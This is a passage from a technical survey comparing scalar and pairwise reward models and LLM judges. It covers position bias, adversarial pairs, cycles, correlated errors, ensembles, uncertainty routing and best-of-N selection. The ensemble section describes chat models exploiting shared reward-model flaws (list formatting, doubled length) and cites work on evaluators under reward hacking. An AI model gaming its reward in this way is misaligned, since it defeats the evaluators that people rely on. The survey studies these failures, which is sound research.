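| GPT-4 | 17.2 | 22.3 | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 6.2 |

Every judge made more mistakes on the adversarial pairs when it read the two responses together, but fewer on the ordinary chat pairs. Comparing ordinary responses helps because the most noticeable difference between them is often relevant to quality, whereas on adversarial pairs the most noticeable difference favours the worse response.

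Jeong and colleagues asked a pairwise judge to explain its choices and examined 100 wrong verdicts by hand. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described a weakness of the response the judge chose. For example, one prompt asked for a witty headline about a study of spinach and intelligence. The judge's explanation included a warning that one headline might be exaggerated, but the judge still chose it.

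They then had the judge critique each response without seeing the other, and use both critiques in the final comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate on the adversarial pairs fell to 45.8%. It was 62.4% when the judge wrote the same kind of separate critiques with both responses in view. The format of the critiques therefore can't explain most of the improvement, which supports the idea that the second response interfered with the judge's assessment of the first. GPT-4o was equally accurate both ways, so a stronger judge may be less vulnerable to this interference.

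### Do absolute scores look steadier because they allow ties?

Whole-number scores can hide a small style bias. If a response's style raises its score from 5 to 6 and the other response also has a 6, the two tie. The MT-Bench experiment counted a flip only when the judge preferred the rewritten answer, so it didn't count ties like this one.

The table shows how often each judge flipped on MT-Bench and how often it declared a tie between the equally compliant IFEval-TweakSet responses, in percent:

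| Judge | Flips, pairwise | Flips, scores | Ties, pairwise | Ties, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 88.0 |

The correct verdict in the IFEval-TweakSet test was a tie, which the pairwise judges could have given but almost never did. The scores tied often, but this may partly come from rounding, because Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the numbers from 1 to 7, weighted by their probabilities, and two such averages would rarely be exactly equal.

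Someone who has to choose a response must break the ties. If they did so at random, half of the ties involving a rewritten MT-Bench answer would become flips. Ties would then explain the whole gap between 9% and 35% if about 52% of the rewritten pairs ended in them. Tripathi and colleagues give no tie rate for MT-Bench, so ties could account for much of the gap.

Ties are a less likely explanation for the other results. When the weaker response broke formatting instructions, the test measured how often the judge ranked the better response higher, so a tie wouldn't count as a success. Jeong and colleagues also used probability-weighted scores on the adversarial pairs, which should make ties rare, and scoring the responses separately still produced fewer errors. Ties probably make absolute scores look more robust on MT-Bench than they are, but some of the advantage seems real.

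Separate scoring also has order effects when the judge is given a list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria could change which response ranked first. This happened on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias in the study. A scalar reward model that reads only the prompt and one response doesn't have this problem.

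### Asking the same judge again

A pairwise judge can also give different verdicts on the same two responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding and maths, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two prompted judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times with the responses in random order. They also scored each response separately 50 times on a ten-point scale.

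The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the flips were concentrated in certain tasks. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks and gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight or ten others. The highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict needn't have a majority.

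The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judges often pick a winner even when their own scores provide little evidence that one response is better. Alternatively, the scores may have been too coarse to show a real difference, because the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, leaving little room for a better response to score higher. The study had no human labels for these tasks, so it can't show which explanation is right.

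Single scores weren't more stable than pairwise verdicts. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. If these errors are roughly normal, a response with an average lead of 0.19 points would score lower than the other in about 41% of attempts, and one with a lead of 0.36 points would do so in about 34%. Both rates are well above the pairwise flip rate of about 14%. These small leads come from averaging 50 scores, and a user who relied on one score for each response would see much more noise.

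Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts makes pairwise verdicts more stable. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 attempts about 87% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 attempts matched it 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output, lowered the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model. Position bias could also have caused some of these flips if the order of the responses still varied between attempts.

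Repeating a comparison can't correct a bias that affects every attempt. A judge that always picks the longer response has a flip rate of zero, but is wrong whenever the shorter response is better.

### Cycles that the judge creates

A pairwise judge makes each comparison separately, so its choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) even when the labels don't. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models compare UltraFeedback responses on instruction following alone. UltraFeedback's ratings on a single criterion can't form a cycle, but the 8-billion-parameter model chose inconsistently in 8.5% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter model in 6.0%.

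These figures may include ties, because Tripathi and colleagues counted any case where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but didn't prefer A to C. If every case were a full cycle, with C preferred to A, and the labels ranked the three responses, at least one of the three choices in each cycle would be wrong. Cycles in 8.5% of sets would then account for at least 2.8 percentage points of the error rate on those comparisons.

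Xu, Ruis and colleagues found fewer strict cycles when they averaged over both orders. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare how sets of three language models responded to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Cycles appeared on 0.25% to 2.9% of the instructions and were most common when the three models were similarly capable.

Treating probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties raised the rate of "non-transitive" results to between 4.0% and 8.5%. But that count includes cases where A beats B while C ties with both, which can happen without contradiction. Scores of 0.12 for A, 0 for B and 0.05 for C would produce this pattern under the Bradley–Terry model.

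Position bias contributed to most of the strict cycles. For the three most similar models, 22 of the 23 cycles occurred on instructions where at least one of the judge's verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made it more consistent between the two orders, yet the number of cycles rose from 23 to 47. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might judge one pair on detail and another on clarity, which can produce a cycle even if no verdict depends on order.

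A judge can avoid cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and still be inaccurate. One that always preferred the longer response would never form a cycle, even if the longer responses were worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave at least one verdict that depended on the order of the responses on over 96% of instructions, but after averaging over both orders, it formed strict cycles on no more than 2.0%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues think that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long responses, determined the averaged preferences.

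### Trained models

Trained pairwise models could learn these inconsistencies from training data labeled by a prompted judge. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from such data. The studies above measured only prompted judges, so it is less clear how often trained models form cycles on ordinary text.

A pairwise model that only outputs a probability doesn't sample its answer, so it should avoid some of the instability seen on repeated runs. Models that write out their reasoning, such as STaR-DPO, can still vary between runs.

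There is less evidence on whether distractors affect trained pairwise models as strongly. Jeong and colleagues tested one fine-tuned judge, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, which can either score responses separately or compare them. It erred on 51.1% of the adversarial pairs when it scored responses separately and on 60.8% when it compared them. Comparing was less accurate on the two largest of the benchmark's four groups of pairs and slightly more accurate on the other two.

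PaTaRM's results suggest the opposite, since the model made fewer errors on average on RM-Bench when it read both responses together. But the average includes pairs where style favours the better response, so it doesn't show that comparing responses made the model less sensitive to style.

The low flip rate of absolute scores is also weak evidence about scalar reward models. A prompted judge can ignore style when instructed to, and its rounded scores can hide a small bias. A scalar reward model learns its preferences from data and outputs a finely graded number, so even a small bonus for style can decide a close pair, as seems to have happened on RM-Bench's hard pairs. To test which design is more vulnerable, researchers could train scalar and pairwise models from the same base model on the same preference data, then add the same distractors to the responses both models evaluate.

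## Can one model correct the other's mistakes?

A scalar and a pairwise model can correct each other's mistakes only when they choose different responses, so the potential for correction depends on how often they disagree and which one is right when they do. No published comparison of trained scalar and pairwise models appears to report either measurement, for in-distribution pairs or for held-out prompts. Studies of other models suggest that different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much two models of similar accuracy can correct each other, though a much stronger judge can correct far more.

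### Why two error rates aren't enough

On Reddit summaries, Munos and colleagues found error rates of about 24% for a scalar model and about 22% for a pairwise model. If two models with these error rates never got the same pair wrong, they would disagree on 46% of pairs, and always choosing the right model when they disagreed would eliminate every mistake. If the scalar model were wrong wherever the pairwise model was wrong, they would disagree on only 2% of pairs. The pairwise model would be right on all of those, so the scalar model couldn't correct any of its mistakes.

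With error rates of 24% and 22%, the two models could both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 22% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 5.3% (0.24 × 0.22).

We can infer more from error rates when one model is much better. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, Dong and colleagues' scalar model was wrong on 13.6% and their pairwise model on 5.3%. Even if the scalar model also made every one of the pairwise model's mistakes, that would leave 8.3% of all pairs where only the scalar model was wrong. The pairwise model could therefore correct at least 61% of the scalar model's mistakes. These error rates don't show how many of the pairwise model's mistakes the scalar model could correct, which could be anywhere from none to all.

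### A table of shared and separate mistakes

A two-by-two table supplies the missing information. This one uses invented numbers for 1,000 pairs, with the same error rates of 24% and 22%:

| | Pairwise right | Pairwise wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar right | 710 | 50 | 760 |
| Scalar wrong | 70 | 170 | 240 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The models choose different responses on 120 pairs, which form the disagreement set. The pairwise model is right on 70 of these, or 58%.

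Suppose an arbiter decides which model to follow whenever the two disagree. A perfect arbiter would still get wrong the 170 pairs that both models get wrong, an error rate of 17%. An arbiter that is right on 75% of the disagreements would make another 30 mistakes, for an error rate of 20%. An arbiter is worth using only if it is right on more than 58% of the disagreements, because always following the pairwise model already achieves that.

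Disagreement between the models is also a useful sign that the pairwise model may be wrong. In this table, the pairwise model is wrong on 42% of the pairs where the two disagree and 19% of the pairs where they agree. But 170 of its 220 mistakes are on pairs where they agree, so checking only the disagreements would miss most of its mistakes.

#### Testing the difference

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for two classifiers, uses only the disagreement set. If the models were equally accurate, each should be right on about half of it. The test statistic here is

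$$\frac{(70-50)^2}{70+50} = 3.3,$$

which falls short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares prompting strategies for language-model judges, applies a continuity correction that makes the test slightly stricter. That would lower the statistic to 3.0.

*Judging the Judges* estimates that a comparison on 400 pairs needs roughly 40 to 50 disagreements for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is enough only if the disagreements split around 70 to 30. With a true split of 58 to 42, a study would need about 280 disagreements, or roughly 2,300 pairs at the disagreement rate in the table.

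Statistical significance doesn't show whether combining the models is worthwhile. If the disagreements split 60 to 60, the statistic would be zero, but a perfect arbiter could still reduce the error rate from 23% to 17%. Greater overlap between the models' mistakes makes combining them less useful, but it makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect. If the mistakes were independent, with the original error rates, the models would disagree on about 354 pairs and the statistic would be only 1.1.

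### How much do mistakes overlap?

Researchers often measure overlap by the correlation between two models' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent. The correlation in the invented table is 0.66, which may be too high based on two studies of prompted judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 classification items. The correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\phi$, the effective number of independent judges is

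$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used preference pairs, which makes it more relevant here. Its ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones on RewardBench, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared mistakes.

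The next table applies these correlations to models with error rates of 24% and 22%. The share that both models get wrong is also the error rate a perfect arbiter would have.

| Correlation between mistakes | Both wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.3% | 35.4% |
| 0.2 (ten judges on preference pairs) | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.39 (nine judges on classification) | 12.2% | 21.6% |
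| 0.66 (the invented table) | 17.0% | 12.0% |

A scalar and a pairwise model could share more mistakes than these judges do, because developers often train both from the same base model on the same labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. The rate was higher for pairs with the same developer or base architecture, and for pairs in which both models were more accurate.

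This measure doesn't work for pairs of responses, because two models that are both wrong about a pair must have chosen the same response. The pattern probably still holds for pairs, in which case a scalar model and a pairwise model built on different base models should be better able to correct each other's mistakes than two built on the same one.

#### Different designs can still make the same mistakes

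The last two sections gave reasons to expect scalar and pairwise models to make different mistakes, such as cycles and position bias. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that a difference in design can matter surprisingly little. They compared two "decision models", which output probabilities without writing any reasoning, with general language models that reason before answering. All the models graded texts against the same written criteria.

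Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of human ratings. For Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the mistakes had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with about 48%. Most of these criteria had more than two possible grades, so a verdict could be wrong without repeating the decision model's mistake. Neither decision model is a reward model that scores or compares whole responses, so these figures can't fill in the missing table.

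#### Wrong labels look like shared mistakes

If a label is wrong, two models that both choose the better response will both count as wrong, even though an arbiter shouldn't change their choice. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the models' real mistakes are independent, and their measured error rates are 24% and 22%. Both models would then appear to be wrong on 9.4% of pairs, rather than the 5.3% expected if their measured errors were independent.

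On RewardBench, bad labels don't seem to explain many of the mistakes that reward models share. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 pairs from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in computer science judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the label on 98% of them. Datasets such as HH-RLHF, where people often disagree, might give a different result.

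Labels from a strong judge would create the opposite problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In a two-by-two table, some pairs that both models get wrong would then appear as pairs that both get right.

#### A baseline for disagreement

Some disagreements are unrelated to how many responses a model takes as input. Two scalar models trained with different random seeds will disagree on some pairs, and a prompted judge can give different verdicts when it repeats a comparison, as Yagubyan showed.

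A study of scalar and pairwise models would therefore need three tables: one for a scalar and a pairwise model, one for two scalar models, and one for two pairwise models. If the mixed pair shared at least as many mistakes as the matched pairs, a scalar and a pairwise model would complement each other no better than two models of the same design. Repeating the comparison on held-out prompts from a new source would show whether the overlap in mistakes changes on unfamiliar data.

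### What ensembles of scalar models show

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with scalar reward models. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

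The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they often chose different responses. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models were right on 71.4% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models to choose among many summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A language model prompted to act as judge, without that training, also preferred the ensembles' choices to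 those of single models.

A scalar and a pairwise model built from the same base model share their pretraining, as the members of the less successful ensemble did. Reading the responses in different formats might make the two models differ more than a new random seed would, but nobody seems to have measured this. In ensembles that need less compute, the members share even more. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several of these, including one that puts multiple output heads on a single network and one that gives each member its own small set of adapter weights. In the work it cites, the adapter ensemble protected better against language models exploiting the reward model's flaws, perhaps because its members differed more.

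Even in the more varied ensembles, every member overrated some of the same features, so averaging didn't help. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one of these ensembles to train a chat model, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Three of the five members, used alone, produced the same result. With summaries, the average length doubled.

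Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why the models' own scores can't reveal this problem. Suppose a response has true quality $q$, and two models on the same scale score it as

$$r_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad r_2 = q + c + u_2,$$

where $c$ is an error they share and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their separate errors. The difference between the scores is $u_1 - u_2$, which doesn't contain $c$. The average reduces the separate errors but keeps all of $c$. The scores would also be exactly the same if the true quality were $q + c$ and there were no shared error. Detecting $c$ takes outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

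Adding a weaker model can also make the result worse. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary scalar model with one that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Both models read one response at a time, so the study doesn't compare scalar models with pairwise ones. When the researchers trained the two models separately and combined their scores, the combination chose worse responses in best-of-N sampling than the ordinary scalar model alone. They attribute this to the weaker model. Training one shared network to produce both outputs worked better. That network's ordinary score was about as good alone as when averaged with the ratings, so most of the benefit came from the shared training.

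### Ways to combine a scalar and a pairwise model

A vote between two models ties on every pair in the disagreement set, so something else has to break the tie.

#### Averaging and confidence

One option is to average the scalar model's score gap and the pairwise model's output $s$, which are both log-odds. This gives a sensible combined preference only if the two are on comparable scales.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, checks this by grouping pairs with similar predicted probabilities. If a model gives its choices in one group a 90% probability but is right on 75% of them, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points there. Dividing all its log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled pairs outside the training set often reduces the overconfidence.

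Suppose the scalar model scores A 3.0 higher than B, and the pairwise model outputs −0.8, which favours B. The raw average is 1.1 in favour of A. If the labelled pairs show that the scalar model's gaps are six times too large, dividing by six reduces its 3.0 to 0.5. The average is then −0.15, which favours B.

Another option is to follow whichever model is more confident. With two models, this always picks the same response as an equally weighted average, because when the models disagree, their opposing preferences partly cancel and the average favors the more confident model's choice. The two methods therefore have the same error rate and differ only in the probability they assign to that choice.

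A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an ordinary scalar model chose the worse response on 433 RewardBench pairs, scoring it 3.8 higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3.8 means 98% confidence. The largest gaps were around 20. A model trained on graded preferences made 282 mistakes, none with a gap above about 2.5. Its smaller gaps may partly reflect a smaller scale, since dividing every score by ten would shrink the gaps without changing any choice. This is another reason to calibrate two models before comparing their confidence.

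A developer could instead fit a weight for each model, perhaps separately for each subject. The pairwise model might get more weight on maths and code, where Dong and colleagues found it much more accurate than the scalar model. But these weights may be wrong for prompts from a new source, because each model's accuracy can change.

#### A third judge

A third model can break the tie. Asking it only about disagreements gives the same choices as having all three vote on every pair, because it can't change the majority when the first two agree. In the invented table, that means 120 calls to the third model instead of 1,000. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three language models decide whether answers meet set requirements. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreed on 22.1% of decisions, which is how often a third vote can matter for that pair.

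The third judge may be less accurate on pairs where the two models disagree than overall, because such pairs tend to be hard. Suppose it is wrong on 15% of all pairs but 35% of the disagreements. Using it only to settle disagreements in the invented table would give an error rate of 21.2%, barely better than the pairwise model alone. Using it on every pair would give 15%, because it could then also correct some of the mistakes that the other two share.

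#### Scores first, then comparisons

A model's separate scores for two responses can conflict with its direct comparison of them. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale were inconsistent with its pairwise verdicts 27.5% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Many such conflicts may come from tied scores, which a comparison could resolve. *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five prompted judges assess how appropriately the responses in 403 pairs used a user's history. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the right response scored higher 63.0% of the time, tied 35.9%, and scored lower 1.1%. When they compared the two responses directly, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time, averaged over both presentation orders.

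One way to combine the models is to follow the scores when they differ and the comparison when they tie. The error rate would be 1.1% plus the comparison mistakes that fall on tied pairs. It could therefore be anywhere from 1.1%, if none of those mistakes fall on tied pairs, to 12.1%, if they all do, which is slightly worse than comparing every pair. The published accuracies fit either case, so they don't determine the combined error rate in this real example, just as in the invented one.

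A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but a developer could treat small score gaps as ties and send those pairs to a pairwise model. This would help only if the pairwise model were more accurate than the scalar model on those pairs.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested a related system, in which a fast reward model handles most pairs and sends the uncertain ones to a slower, stronger judge. The fast model is an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model they trained on 6,766 pairs. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment shows a reasoning judge correcting a pairwise model. It doesn't test whether a pairwise model can correct a scalar one.

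#### Estimating uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because people would disagree about a pair, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues wanted to detect the second kind of uncertainty, since a judge with broader knowledge may help there but can do little about a real difference in taste.

They used a method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP). The network first turns the prompt and both responses into a vector $h$. A layer with fixed random weights turns $h$ into a longer list of features, $\phi(h)$, and trained weights $\beta$ turn those into a raw output, $g = \phi(h)^\top\beta$. After training, the team ran the model over the training data once more to compute a matrix $\Sigma$, which captures how well the training pairs cover each direction in the space of features. The uncertainty of a new pair is

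$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. It is close to 1 when the pair resembles many training pairs, and larger when it doesn't.

The final output is $g/u$, so greater unfamiliarity moves the probability towards 0.5. A raw output of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77 when $u$ is 1 and 0.69 when $u$ is 1.5. Dividing by $u$ doesn't change which response the model prefers. The added components raised the error rate only slightly compared with a standard pairwise model, by 0.4 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RM-Bench.

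#### The routing rule and its results

The system averages the fast model's output and the uncertainty $u$ over both orders of the two responses. If the average uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the fast model's. As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing. The table gives the error rates in percent, averaged over the categories of each benchmark:

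| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Uncertainty routing | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| RewardBench | All | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| RM-Bench | None | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 23.4 | 26.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 18.1 | 22.9 |
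| RM-Bench | All | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Random routing helps roughly in proportion to the number of judge calls, because the judge is better than the fast model. Uncertainty routing helps more with the same number of calls. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69% of the improvement from using the judge on every comparison, with 44.1% of the calls. On RewardBench, it achieved 86% with 42.5%.

Part of this advantage comes from extra computing time, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, at the 44.1% setting, uncertainty routing took 3,007 seconds and random routing took 2,615. Interpolating between the random-routing results suggests that the 4.8-point advantage would shrink to about 3.4 points if both methods took the same time.

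Random routing is also a weak baseline. A simpler uncertainty rule would send the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5, which any scalar or pairwise model can identify without an SNGP. The main experiments don't include that rule, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on this measure of uncertainty.

#### Can the weaker model correct the stronger one?

Overall, the combination never beat the judge alone. The judge mostly corrected the fast model, whose main contribution was to save time. The exception was RewardBench's Chat category, which has 358 pairs. The fast model alone got 15 wrong and the judge alone got 16 wrong, but the combination got only 6 wrong when 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs went to the judge.

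This result means that the fast model and the judge shared at most six mistakes, assuming the judge gave the same verdicts in each run, because choosing between two verdicts can't fix a pair that both get wrong. Each was therefore right on at least nine pairs that the other got wrong. The numbers are small, and Chat is the most favourable category, so luck may have contributed. But the result shows that two models of similar accuracy can sometimes correct each other.

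Rao and Callison-Burch found much less of this. They also let a fast model, Jev, keep its confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. When the fallback was a fast, cheap language model, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Jev's confidence usually indicated which of its verdicts were more likely to be wrong. But the fallback could rarely have done worse on the verdicts Jev kept, because when Jev was confident and wrong, the language models were usually wrong too.

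These results are compatible because Xu and colleagues measure their large gains against a weak first model, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare the combination with the best judge available. Routing to a better judge saves money when that judge is expensive, but it is more accurate than the judge alone only if the first model is right on enough of the pairs that the judge gets wrong.

Routing is less attractive between a scalar and a pairwise model of the same size. DeepSeek-R1 is far slower than either, but a pairwise model without written reasoning needs only a few times as much compute per pair as a scalar model. If the pairwise model is more accurate, a developer choosing between two responses could use it for every pair. Keeping the scalar model would then be worthwhile only if it corrected some of the pairwise model's mistakes.

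#### Effects on training

Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts. Training with the pairwise model alone raised the language model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge, selected by uncertainty, raised it to 29.8%, while sending a random 17.5% raised it to 28.5%.

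The trained model averaged 7.65 out of 10 on MT-Bench without the judge and 7.71 with the same uncertainty routing. A run that sent a random 6.4% of comparisons to the judge also scored 7.71. The trained model improved much less than accuracy on labelled pairs did.

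## Which kind selects better when there are more than two responses?

Neither design is consistently better at choosing among many responses. A pairwise model that writes out its reasoning beat scalar models by several points on maths problems, but one that didn't was slightly worse than the scalar models in the same test. Choosing by comparison also takes more computation. For both designs, a low error rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice among many responses.

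### Turning comparisons into a choice

A scalar model scores each of the N responses once, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A pairwise model only compares two responses at a time, so the developer also needs a rule for picking a single winner from those comparisons.

The most thorough method is to compare every response with every other. The developer can then count wins, or add up the model's raw outputs so that a decisive win counts for more than a narrow one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and notes that comparing only a sample of the pairs would require less computation.

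In a knockout tournament, the preferred response in each pair goes through to the next round. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses this method because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of responses, N, rather than to N². *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead makes one pass through the responses in random order. The model compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on, which takes as many comparisons as a knockout.

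The table counts how many times the model has to run, with both orders for every pair:

| Method | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar scores | 8 | 64 |
| Every pair | 56 | 4,032 |
| Knockout | 14 | 126 |
| One pass | 14 | 126 |

These counts understate the difference because each pairwise run processes two responses. If the responses are much longer than the prompt, a knockout among eight processes about 3.5 times as much text as scalar scoring, and comparing every pair processes 14 times as much. The rules also differ in speed. With enough hardware, a developer can run all 56 comparisons at once, but a knockout needs three rounds and one pass needs seven steps, each run in sequence.

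### How mistakes build up

Suppose one of eight responses is the best, and a pairwise model prefers it to any other with probability 0.8. In a knockout tournament, the best response has to win three comparisons. If the model's mistakes are independent, it selects the best response with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

In one pass, the best response's chance of being selected depends on its place in the list. If it comes last, it needs to win only one comparison, which it does with probability 0.8. If it comes first or second, it has to win seven in a row, and the probability falls to 0.21. The average over all positions is 0.42. If every pair is compared instead, a single loss doesn't eliminate a response. The best response then gets the most wins about two-thirds of the time, assuming the other seven are evenly matched and ties are broken at random.

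A scalar model with the same accuracy on pairs would choose the best response about 45% of the time, if the other seven responses are equally good and its scoring errors are independent and normally distributed. Comparing every pair looks better here because it averages over many independent mistakes. But a bias, such as undervaluing short responses, can recur in every comparison, so averaging may not remove it.

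Judging each match several times can also reduce mistakes if they are independent. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a knockout in which the majority verdict decides each match. With five independent verdicts per match, the chance of winning a match would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, and of surviving three rounds from 0.51 to 0.84. A pairwise model that only outputs a probability can't benefit from this, because its verdicts don't vary between runs.

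#### When several responses are good enough

Often the aim is to find an acceptable response rather than the single best one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that comparing every pair and picking the response with the most wins always finds one if the model correctly judges every pair containing one acceptable and one unacceptable response. With three acceptable responses and five unacceptable ones, each acceptable response wins at least five comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most four. The response with the most wins is therefore acceptable even if the model misjudges pairs within either group.

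A knockout gives the same guarantee, because only another acceptable response can eliminate an acceptable one. The choice of rule therefore matters only when the model misjudges some of the mixed pairs or when the developer cares which acceptable response wins.

#### Cycles and the luck of the draw

If the model's preferences form a cycle, the first-round pairings can decide which response wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. If the first round is A against B and C against D, then C beats A in the final. If it is A against C and B against D, B wins. If it is B against C and A against D, A wins.

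In one pass through A, B and C, the last response always wins, because it beats whichever response won the first comparison. Comparing every pair removes this effect of order but leaves all three tied on wins. Adding up the raw outputs would usually break the tie in favour of the response with the most decisive win.

The order of comparisons in a knockout seems to matter little in practice, at least on problems with definite answers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockouts among eight responses with prompted judges, and found that each judge's preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of sets of three. Redrawing the bracket five times per problem changed the results only slightly. Guan and Du attribute this to most problems having several correct responses, so an unlucky draw rarely eliminates all of them.

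### Choosing among the outputs of eleven models

In *LLM-BLENDER*, an early test of pairwise selection, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) collected responses to each instruction from 11 open language models and trained PairRanker, a pairwise model with 400 million parameters, to choose among them. PairRanker compared every pair of responses in both orders and added up the raw outputs.

ChatGPT also compared every pair of responses, which gave each response a rank from 1 (best) to 11. On 5,000 test instructions, PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20. Two models that scored responses separately, SimCLS and SummaReranker, averaged 3.50 and 3.66. Always using the best single language model gave 3.90, and choosing at random gave 6.14. PairRanker's choice was among the top three 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.7% for SimCLS and 57.5% for SummaReranker.

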